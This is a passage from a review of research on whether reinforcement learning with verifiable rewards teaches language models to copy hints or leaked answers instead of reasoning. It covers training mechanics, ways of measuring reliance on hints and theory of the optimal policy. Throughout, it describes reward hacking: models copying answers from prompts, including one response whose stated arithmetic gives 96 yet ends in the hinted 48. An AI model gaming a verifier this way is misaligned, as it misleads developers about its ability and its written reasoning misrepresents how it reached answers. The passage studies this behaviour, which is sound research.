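# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards teach language models to exploit hints instead of reasoning?

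## Verifiable rewards, hints and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program called the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the final answer with a reference and ignores everything the model wrote before it. A model that copies the answer from a hint in its prompt therefore gets the same reward as one that works it out. The training could teach better reasoning, a habit of using hints, or some of each.

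Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on preference judgements, scores each response. They replaced that second model with a function that gives ten points for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. They acknowledged that earlier work had done the same for mathematics alone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the accuracy of a model trained this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over one training run on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags.

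### One problem, one training step

RLVR is usually the last stage of training. Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses, and preference training shifts it towards whichever of two responses a person or another model rated higher. Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR after all three stages, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

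A counting problem from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) can illustrate a single step. Seven books stand in a row: two Chinese, two English and three on mathematics. The two Chinese books must be next to each other, as must the two English books, and no two mathematics books may touch. How many arrangements are there? If each language pair forms a block, the two blocks can be ordered in 2 ways, and the books within each block can also be ordered in 2 ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. The three mathematics books must then go in the three gaps before, between and after the blocks, one in each. They can do so in 6 ways, so the total is 8 × 6 = 48.

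Many developers now run the training step with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of responses to the same prompt; DeepSeek-R1 used 16. Each response has a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and then a final answer. The verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with 48 and assigns a reward r_i of 1 or 0. Each response then gets an advantage, a measure of how it did relative to its own group:

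A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of the 16 responses end in 48, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeekMath assigns the same advantage to every token in a response, so a correct final number reinforces a clever idea, a detour and an arithmetic slip equally. To prevent abrupt changes in the model, training caps how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

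The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to problems that nearly every response gets right or nearly every response gets wrong. If only one of the 16 responses reached 48, its advantage would be about +3.87, and training would more strongly reinforce whatever method it used.

If no response reaches 48, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single response succeeds. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, it has only about a 15% chance of learning anything from a group of 16. Engineers often add hints to training prompts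 for this reason.

### A copied answer earns the same reward

Wang and colleagues placed the correct answer in front of each problem, where it could pass for a problem number. One response to the bookshelf problem described a sensible plan, with the language pairs placed first and the mathematics books in the gaps, but then concluded that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. That product is 96, and the 48 came from the hint rather than the calculation.

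The verifier finds 48 and gives the full reward. A response with the valid derivation gets the same reward and, in the same group, the same advantage, so the update makes both responses more likely, including the false equation in the one that copied the answer. Copying here is a shortcut, a way to earn the reward without the reasoning the task's designers wanted. Wang and colleagues treat it as reward hacking, which means earning high reward through a flaw in the task, data or verifier without doing the intended task. The flaw here is in the prompt, since 48 is the correct answer and the verifier accepted it correctly.

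*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that one earlier survey presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Another survey locates the method's weakness in rewarding answers without checking the reasoning behind them. Each view is right for some tasks, since a proof checker that accepts a full proof has checked the argument, while a verifier that accepts the number 48 has checked only the number.

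*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues formally that training records cannot separate correct responses from hacks without another source of feedback on correctness, even if the records include every prompt, response, verifier label, probability and gradient. The result concerns responses that the verifier wrongly accepts. Right answers copied from a hint raise a similar difficulty whenever the written steps look sound, so researchers use counterfactual tests, in which they run the problem again with the hint removed or altered.

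A model's written reasoning can also have little effect on its answer when the prompt contains no hint. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle-like tasks. On 19 of them, the model's final answers came to depend less on its written reasoning during training.

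### Kinds of auxiliary context

Auxiliary context is anything in the prompt or working environment beyond the problem itself. A hint is auxiliary context that points towards a particular answer or method, rightly or wrongly. On the bookshelf problem the main kinds might look like this:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Leaked answer | "Problem ID: 48" |
| Partial solution | "Treat each language pair as a single block." |
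| Suggestion attributed to a source | "A Stanford professor believes the answer is 96." |
| Metadata | A tag marked "answer key" that holds the number 96 |
| Distracting text | A pasted chat about train times |

These kinds of hint can overlap. A leaked answer is any hint containing the answer the verifier will accept, so an answer-key tag containing 48 would be both metadata and a leaked answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models with the professor and tag hints, as well as a claim that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, a note on what the automatic grader expected, and an answer key obtained through unauthorised access. All of these hints pointed to wrong answers, so the test measures whether a model follows a hint, but not how much it would gain from copying a correct one.

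Partial solutions differ in how much work they leave for the model. Xia and colleagues contrast the advice to try factoring the left-hand side of an equation with a hint that gives the finished factorisation, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). A model could have thought of trying that without help. The finished factorisation completes the critical step, so a correct answer that follows is little evidence of whether the model could have done that step itself.

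Added text can lower a model's accuracy even when it doesn't suggest an answer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to 11 benchmarks. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document in the prompt, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, varied the quality of the added text. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B answered 96.2% of their science questions correctly with nothing added, which left little room for improvement. Its accuracy was 97.1% with one helpful snippet and 79.9% with one misleading snippet.

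### Three claims about context

Discussions of hints often conflate three claims about RLVR that each need separate evidence: that it makes models better at using context, that it makes them more inclined to trust context, and that it makes their success depend on context.

A model makes better use of text when it gains more from helpful text and loses less to useless text. Lee and colleagues found mixed results after reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes. With distractors that resembled the question, the average score of the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 24.6 to 31.5 after this training. An 8-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs fell from 23.0 to 21.6 on tests where the distractor was a random chat.

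Trust, a readiness to accept what the context says whether or not it deserves acceptance, may not be a single quantity. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) followed OLMo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, through its training stages. The model's score for sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of a source's methods rose from 0.39 after preference training to 0.61 after the last round of RLVR. Its score for sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed near zero, moving from 0.02 to 0.06. A blanket statement that RLVR makes models more trusting, or less, would miss this difference.

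Dependence is how much of a model's success comes from the hint. If a model solves 40% of problems with no hint and 90% with the right answer in the prompt, 50 percentage points of its success depend on the hint. This gap doesn't show whether the model trusts the hint. Given a wrong answer, it might detect the error and still solve 40%, or it might copy the answer and fall to 5%. A wide gap also doesn't prove that training damaged the model's reasoning. That would require its no-hint accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the original problem with no auxiliary context, to be lower than it was before training or lower than it would have been after comparable training without hints.

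### When following a hint is sensible

Using a reliable hint is often the right thing to do. If a model solves 60% of a class of problems unaided and the hints it is given are right 95% of the time, it will score 35 percentage points higher by copying every hint than by working alone. Models also have to depend on context to some extent to be useful with documents, tools and notes. A user who pastes in a colleague's partial solution, for example, presumably wants the model to build on it.

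Relying on a hint becomes a failure when the conditions that made it sensible no longer hold. If every hint in the training set is right, checking hints never increases the reward, and the model may still not check them in settings where they are often wrong. Some tasks also call for an independent answer. Someone who asks a model to check whether 96 is right for the bookshelf problem learns nothing if the model just repeats 96, however reliable the person who proposed it.

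Exploiting hints also misleads developers, who read a rising reward as a sign of rising ability. Wang and colleagues compared a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with leaked answers against one trained without them. The model trained with leaks learned to copy the answers, and it failed when the hint was removed or changed. Its training reward reflected its access to the answer more than its skill at solving the problems.

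### Hinted and ordinary training

In ordinary RLVR, as *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) describes it, the model generates a complete solution from the original prompt. Hinted training adds extra context to some or all of the training prompts. Experimenters add leaked answers to study copying, while engineers add partial help so that the model can learn something from problems it would otherwise always fail.

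The engineers' methods differ in whether the hint stays in the input during the update. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models that reason about images with tools, first has the model try each problem eight times without help. On hard problems it then adds a hint from an expert model, but removes it from the input before computing the update, so that the model is trained to produce the same solution without the hint. Xia and colleagues keep the hint during the update and favour hints that lead to solutions the model might plausibly have written without help.

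Evidence from hinted training does not carry over directly to ordinary training. In hinted training, the prompt contains a leaked answer, and a model can earn the reward by copying it. Ordinary prompts are not meant to contain an answer to copy. If a model follows hints more after ordinary RLVR, either the change is a side effect of learning something else or the training data contains leaks that nobody noticed. Unnoticed leaks are plausible, since Wang and colleagues cite coding agents that looked ahead to later versions of a software project, which already contained the solution. An experiment with planted leaks can show what RLVR is able to teach, but not how often ordinary training teaches it.

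Most finished models have gone through several kinds of training, which complicates comparisons. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions before any reinforcement learning of its own. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning, wrote those solutions. A comparison that uses the model from that stage as its baseline may therefore miss habits it had already picked up from them. The OLMo 3 family also includes variants that apply reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, which allow a cleaner comparison.

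An experiment could compare a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before RLVR with one from after it, giving both the same problems with no hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong hint. It would test whether the later checkpoint gives the wrong hinted answer more often, after subtracting how often each checkpoint gives that answer without the hint. It would also test whether accuracy rises more between the two checkpoints with a correct hint than with no hint. Better reasoning should raise accuracy without a hint, and the same training run can both improve reasoning and make the model more likely to copy hints.

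## Measuring reliance on a hint separately from reasoning

Researchers can separate a model's skill at solving problems from what it gains from a hint by giving it each problem with no hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong hint, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They need many responses to each version, because a reasoning model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single response is not enough to work out what caused an answer. They ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 times on each question with a hint and 100 times without one.

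### Accuracy, follow rate and log-odds shift

No-hint accuracy is the baseline. The benefit from correct hints is accuracy with a correct hint minus no-hint accuracy. The harm from wrong hints is no-hint accuracy minus accuracy with a wrong hint.

When a wrong hint lowers accuracy, the model may have copied the hinted answer or gone wrong in some other way. The follow rate, which is the share of responses that give the hinted answer, helps to tell these apart. Some of those responses would have given that answer anyway, so Macar and colleagues subtract how often it appears without the hint:

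corrected follow rate = P(answer X | hint for X) − P(answer X | no hint)

If a model picks a certain wrong option 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with a hint pointing to it, its raw follow rate is 50% and its corrected follow rate is the difference, 30 percentage points. The correction matters most for multiple-choice questions, because in open-ended mathematics a model seldom produces a particular wrong number without a hint.

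Percentage points are awkward for comparing easy and hard questions, because a probability near 0 or 1 has less room to move. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, use the log-odds shift instead:

log-odds shift = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of the hinted answer without the hint, and p₁ is its probability with the hint. A hint that quadruples the odds raises a probability of 50% to 80%, and a probability of 5% to about 17%. These rises are 30 and about 12 percentage points, but the log-odds shift is 1.39 in both cases. In three small reasoning models, Guo and colleagues found that the average shift was roughly constant across answers whose probability without the hint was between 10% and 90%. Within that range, the log-odds shift compares questions of different difficulty more fairly than the rise in percentage points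 does.

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) shows that this rate combines two quantities, the model's initial preference for the truth, measured as log P(true answer) − log P(false answer), and how far the pressure lowers that preference. Pressure that lowers the preference by 2 flips the answer if the preference started at 1, but not if it started at 3. Training that makes a model surer of its correct answers could therefore reduce its flip rate without changing how far hints lower that preference.

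### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two training runs start from the same model. One produces a "solver" and the other a "copier", with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Solver | 55 | 70 | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Copier | 40 | 95 | 5 | 55 | 35 |

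Only the solver has learned to solve more problems. Without a hint, its accuracy is 15 points higher than before training, while the copier's is unchanged. The copier reaches 95% because it gains far more from correct hints than the solver does, though it also loses far more to wrong ones. It can still solve 40% of problems unaided, but it makes little use of that ability when the prompt contains a hint.

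A developer who looked only at hinted prompts could easily prefer the copier. If every hint is correct, as in a training set with leaked answers, the copier scores 95% and the solver 70%. If 80% of the hints are correct, the copier still scores higher, at 77% to 65%. The solver scores higher only when fewer than about 62% of the hints are correct. An average over hinted prompts is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports results for correct and wrong hints separately.

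Before training, correct hints closed 20 of the 60 points between the solver's no-hint accuracy and 100%. Afterwards, they closed 15 of the remaining 45, which is also a third. The smaller benefit therefore doesn't show that the solver got worse at using hints, because it also had fewer failures left to fix. For the copier, correct hints closed 55 of 60 points.

Guo and colleagues give an exact identity for such before-and-after comparisons. In log-odds of the hinted answer:

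shift after training = shift before training + change on the hinted prompt − change on the unhinted prompt

If all the invented problems are equally hard, a correct hint shifts the log-odds by 0.8 before training. The solver's training adds 0.4 on the hinted prompt and 0.6 on the unhinted prompt, so the shift falls to 0.6. The copier's training adds 2.5 on the hinted prompt and nothing on the unhinted one, so the shift rises to 3.3. The solver seems less responsive to hints mainly because it has improved on the unhinted prompt.

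*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with leaked answers against training without them, as Wang and colleagues did. It concluded that a model trained with leaks loses its reasoning ability, but showing a loss would also require the starting model's accuracy without hints.

Experimenters can also add text that names no answer, to check that the effect comes from the hint and not just from the longer prompt. De Marez and colleagues did this with prompts in which the user mentioned a role, such as child or professor, but endorsed no answer. These prompts flipped fewer than 1% of answers, while prompts in which the user endorsed a wrong answer flipped between 17% and 55%.

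Training runs vary by chance too. *DataFlex-RL* (2026), which compares ways of choosing training data, uses the same 12 random seeds for each method in its main comparison. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) ran each condition only once, for 60 training steps. It found that a suspected flaw in the data did not become a shortcut. This is evidence against a shortcut that models learn quickly, but one could still develop in a longer run.

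### Two definitions of a shortcut response

These measures describe a model's behaviour over many responses, but researchers who build shortcut detectors need a label for each response. Zhang and colleagues label a response a shortcut if the answer is correct with the hint but wrong without it. Wang and colleagues apply the label if the model fails when they replace the hint with a wrong one, which they call a stricter test than removal. Both groups use their labels to evaluate detectors that check how early in the chain of thought a model has its answer.

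The definitions give different results for a model that can solve a problem but copies any hint it sees. The model still solves the problem when the experimenter removes the hint, so the removal test doesn't label its original response as reliant on the hint. The replacement test does, because the model copies the wrong hint that the experimenter substitutes. Replacement is more accurate here, since the original answer did come from the hint. But replacement can also mislabel a response based on genuine reasoning, because a model might derive the right answer when the hint agrees with it, yet give way when a wrong hint contradicts it.

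The invented models show how much the choice matters. Suppose again that all problems are equally hard, and that the experimenter reruns each successful hinted response once. These are the shares of those successes that each definition would label as shortcuts:

| Model | Hint removed | Hint replaced by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% |
| Solver | 45% | 55% |
| Copier | 60% | 95% |

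Removing the hint gives the copier the same rate as the model it started from, because the two models are equally accurate without a hint. Replacing the hint identifies the copier, but it also labels more than half of the solver's successes as reliant on the hint.

Many of these labels are due to chance because both definitions, as worded, compare one response with one rerun. Suppose a model ignores hints and solves a certain problem with probability p. When it succeeds with a hint, it will still fail the rerun with probability 1 − p, and either definition will then wrongly label the success as a shortcut. This happens to 10% of its successes on a problem it nearly always solves (p = 0.9) and 80% on one it seldom solves (p = 0.2).

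Both groups used difficult mathematics problems that a small model, Llama 3 8B, solved at least occasionally, and a model can fail such problems by chance. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues reduced the effect of chance failures by taking shortcut examples only from models trained with loopholes and clean examples only from models trained without them.

Rerunning each version many times replaces the yes-or-no label with a comparison of success rates. With 100 runs per version, the success rate on a problem that the model solves half the time has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. A 30-point drop would therefore stand out, but a 10-point drop might be noise. Xia and colleagues instead score how much each correct hinted solution relies on the hint. Lower average reliance gives a stronger guarantee of success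 without the hint.

Chance also inflates follow rates that come from single runs. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the hinted one. OLMo-3-7B-Think switched to the hinted answer in 26.3% of hinted runs on average. The model answered 67.7% of the questions correctly without a hint, and Young picked the hinted answer at random from the three wrong options, so the model would have given that answer about 11% of the time anyway. If it had ignored the hints and drawn a fresh answer each time, it would have switched to the hinted answer in at most about 10% of runs, so chance could explain part of the 26.3% but not most of it. The true contribution of chance was probably smaller, because Young set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

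Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, directly measured how often models change their answers by chance. They replayed conversations in which a user pushed back on a model's answer, and ran an otherwise identical control without the pushback. On the deeper problems in their arithmetic set, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers in the control. Without this control, those changes would have looked like effects of the pushback.

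### Ceilings, answer positions and the choice of questions

A model that already gets 96% of questions right can gain at most 4 percentage points from correct hints, however readily it would copy them. Wrong hints can't lower accuracy by more than the model's accuracy without hints, which is small for a weak model. If training raises no-hint accuracy, the harm in percentage points can therefore grow even if the model doesn't rely on hints any more than before.

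The log-odds shift reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a model gives the hinted answer in every run, the log-odds are infinite. Guo and colleagues avoid this by adding half a count to each side, so that k hinted answers in n runs give log((k + ½) / (n − k + ½)). With 500 runs, the highest possible value is 6.9. An answer that appeared in 495 of 500 unhinted runs starts at 4.5, so its measured shift can't exceed 2.4. When they simulated hints with a constant average effect, this ceiling made the measured effect shrink near the top of the range.

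In multiple-choice tests, a preference for one position can look like hint following. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A under all four orders of the options, so it was right only when "heat" came first. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that models consistently scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the correct answer came first. One of Young's six hints consisted only of moving the chosen wrong answer to position A, so a model that merely favours A would appear to follow it.

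An experimenter can control for this bias by using the same order of options in all three versions and placing the correct answer in each position equally often. A model can still recognise some answers from their wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options for 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, and moved the correct option through all four positions. The models' success rates stayed within 2.2 points of those with the original order, so position bias did not explain how they found the answers.

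The choice of questions can matter as much as the wording of the hint. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge 240 short moral stories, then had a user state the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Across ten models, the user's opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's own 21 earlier judgements were divided than on stories where they all agreed. A test with many borderline questions will therefore make a model look more suggestible. RLVR can make a model more or less certain about a question, so the same set may contain more borderline cases for one checkpoint than for the other.

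Guo and colleagues dealt with this by choosing 800 question-and-answer pairs for each model, with unhinted probabilities spread across the whole range. De Marez and colleagues compared two models only on questions where both initially favoured the true answer. That is sensible for comparing susceptibility to pressure, but it would exclude every problem that a model learned to solve during training, so measuring gains in no-hint accuracy requires the full set.

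Macar and colleagues wanted to study how hints affect reasoning, so they kept only the 40 questions on which a hint raised the hinted answer's probability by more than 10 points. The average effect on these questions would exaggerate how often hints work in general. Some questions can also pass the 10-point threshold by chance. With 100 runs per version, an answer that appears half the time with or without the hint will pass it about 7% of the time.

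More runs per problem can't make up for having few problems. *H²R* (2026), which uses hints in the reward for mathematics training, reports a gain of 15.2 points for its main hint condition on a test of 46 problems. Resampling whole problems, along with all the responses to each, gave a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 26.1 points.

### When higher no-hint accuracy is a real gain

No-hint accuracy can also rise for reasons other than better reasoning. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept that RLVR works on tasks with checkable answers. But they consider claims of better reasoning provisional until researchers have ruled out unequal sampling budgets, models guessing instead of abstaining, and benchmark problems that were in the training data.

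The sampling budget is the number of attempts a model gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with its starting model's pass@1 could therefore show a gain of 63 percentage points even if training had changed nothing.

Tu and colleagues reran several well-known models with the same verifier, the same family of prompts and 32 single attempts per problem. These are some of their results on the 2024 AIME, with the model that each one started from under the same protocol:

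| Trained model | Reported score | Score when rerun | Starting model when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | 31.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 31.2 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | 67.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 15.6 |

On this test, Open-RS3's gain disappeared and STILL-3's nearly did. The random seed and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points, so DeepScaleR's 7-point advantage is fairly modest. DAPO-Qwen-32B kept a 36-point advantage, far too large to be noise. Tu and colleagues warn that the reported scores used different metrics and settings, so the drop from reported to rerun scores reflects sensitivity to evaluation choices, not the effect of the budget alone.

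Accuracy can also rise because a model stops declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions, gets 40 right and leaves the rest blank. If training teaches it to guess on the 40 it left blank, it will get about 10 more right, and its accuracy will rise from 40% to about 50% with no better reasoning. Tu and colleagues check for this by comparing accuracy on the questions that every model attempted.

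On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy on the shared questions barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for most of the extra guessing, because a third model of that size, trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, left just 76 unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 left 81, but in this case accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

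To test for contamination, Tu and colleagues showed models only the first 80% of each problem's text and checked whether they still reached the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so on 58.0% of problems from MATH-500, an older benchmark, and on none from the 2025 AIME. A Llama model did so on 2.8% of the MATH-500 problems and none of the AIME problems. Tu and colleagues conclude that the training data of some Qwen models probably overlapped substantially with older benchmarks.

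The AIME is much harder than MATH-500, so the contrast between them is weaker evidence of memorisation than it appears. Even with the full text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 6.6% of the 2025 AIME problems. The 2024 and 2025 AIME are closer in difficulty, and the gap between their scores is smaller. Given the first 40% of each problem, Qwen3-8B-Base answered three of the 30 problems from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025. The high score on MATH-500 is harder to explain without memorisation, and a memorised answer can raise accuracy without a hint just as a leaked answer raises accuracy with one.

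The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test for the Qwen2.5 models because they came out in 2024, before the exam. In the matched reruns, Qwen2.5-32B scored 9.2% on it and DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 37.0%. This 28-point gain is good evidence that RLVR can raise no-hint accuracy without help from memorised test answers.

Such a gain means that the model succeeds more often per attempt, but not necessarily that it can solve problems its starting model never could. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained with reinforcement learning 256 attempts at each of 200 problems from MATH-500. The original solved 96.5% of them at least once and the trained version 95.0%, a difference of three problems. The trained version also tried fewer different opening calculations, averaging 3.3 per problem against the original's 10.2.

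*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that models training as a shift of probability between solution strategies shared by many problems. If each strategy suits only some problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. If success also becomes less likely on the hardest problems, the starting model outperforms the trained one when both get enough attempts.

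This doesn't happen on every task. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), where models rated the quality of images, those trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead at every sampling budget, though extra attempts narrowed the gap. Tu and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attempts for both the starting model and the trained one, with at least three random seeds. The plot shows whether the trained model's advantage lasts as attempts increase.

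## What theory predicts when a prompt gives away the answer

Suppose a training prompt contains the correct answer, and the model sometimes copies it and sometimes works the problem out. In theory, how often the trained model copies depends on what training can change. If training can adjust the probability of every possible response separately, copying increases by a limited amount and then levels off. If it can only change how often the model uses each strategy, copying replaces working the problem out.

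### The optimum with a penalty

Take one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training with a penalty for leaving the starting model maximises

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

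The best π has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substituting that into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

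For any two responses a and b, the formula implies

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If both responses pass the verifier, their rewards are equal and the exponential is 1, so training doesn't change the odds between them. It does move probability from rejected responses to accepted ones.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the starting model's responses copy a correct hint, and the other 90% reason and reach the right answer 40% of the time. The verifier accepts the 10% that copy and the 36% that reason correctly, so copying makes up 0.10/0.46, or about 22%, of the accepted responses.

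As the penalty weakens, the optimum approaches the starting model with all its rejected responses removed, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the filtered model. In the example, the filtered model copies 22% of the time and reasons correctly 78% of the time. That is more than double the starting model's rate of copying, but weakening the penalty further can't raise it above 22%, because no rejected responses are left to remove.

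The penalty has to be there, however small. Dymetman shows that without it, infinitely many models are equally good. A model that always copies the answer earns an average reward of 1, and so does one that always reasons correctly. Some developers drop the penalty, arguing that it holds back long chains of thought, and the objective then doesn't determine how much the model should copy.

The limit also depends on the problem. If reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, copying makes up 0.10/0.19 of the accepted responses, or 53%. If it succeeds 90% of the time, copying makes up 11%. Pooling problems with different success rates can therefore mislead, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way*. Before training, the hard problem contributes few accepted responses, so copying is 18% of the pooled accepted responses. Once the model passes both problems every time, they count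 equally and the pooled share is 32%. The odds between copying and correct reasoning haven't changed on either problem, but an experimenter could mistake the increase for a growing preference for copying.

### A model that can only choose its strategy

The filtered model in the example never makes a reasoning error. The starting model got 60% of its reasoning attempts wrong, so it would have to become much better at reasoning to reach this optimum, and the formula assumes that it can.

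Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, make the opposite assumption. In their theory, a model first picks a reasoning pattern and then produces an answer, and each pattern has a success rate that training can't change. The optimal share of a pattern is then proportional to its starting share times exp(success rate/β). Copying a correct hint succeeds every time and reasoning 40% of the time, so the odds of copying over reasoning grow by a factor of exp(0.6/β). For the example, the two optima give these shares of copying:

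| Penalty strength β | Every response adjustable | Only the strategy adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 98% |

Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical value of β in practice. At that value the strategy chooser would copy practically always.

Their experiments give the assumption some support. They trained models on a number game, long sums and harder mathematics, and sorted the responses into patterns, partly using another language model. Training moved the models towards patterns that succeeded more often, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely changed. However, none of the tasks included a hint. And because the assumption itself rules out any improvement in how well a model carries out a strategy, a theory built on it can't show that training with hints fails to improve reasoning.

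A real model falls between the two cases, since it can improve its reasoning somewhat but can't remove all errors. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent the filtered model, weakening the penalty tends to push it towards a few outputs that pass reliably. In his example, three of five possible outputs are valid. One candidate model stays close to the filtered model's proportions and gives a valid output 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output and gives a valid output 98% of the time. With a weak enough penalty, the second scores higher despite losing most of the variety. Copying a correct hint passes more reliably than reasoning through a hard problem, so weakening the penalty should also favour copying.

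The strategy chooser may still take a long time to settle on copying. Chen and colleagues prove that training converges quickly on the best pattern if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every other pattern. That condition holds in the example, where overall accuracy is 46% and reasoning alone succeeds 40% of the time. It can fail when copying is rare and the model has a good alternative. Suppose the model copies in 1% of responses, reasons carefully in 20% with a success rate of 70%, and guesses hastily in 79% with a success rate of 30%. Its accuracy is about 39%, well below that of careful reasoning, so training first reinforces careful reasoning along with copying. The theorem's upper bound on the length of this stage can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. A model that almost never copies at the start might not learn to copy in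 a training run of ordinary length.

### When following a hint pays

So far every hint has been correct. Now suppose that hints are correct with probability c, reasoning succeeds with probability s, and the model can't tell correct hints from incorrect ones. Always following the hint gives an average reward of c and reasoning gives s, so following the hint gives a higher average reward only when c exceeds s.

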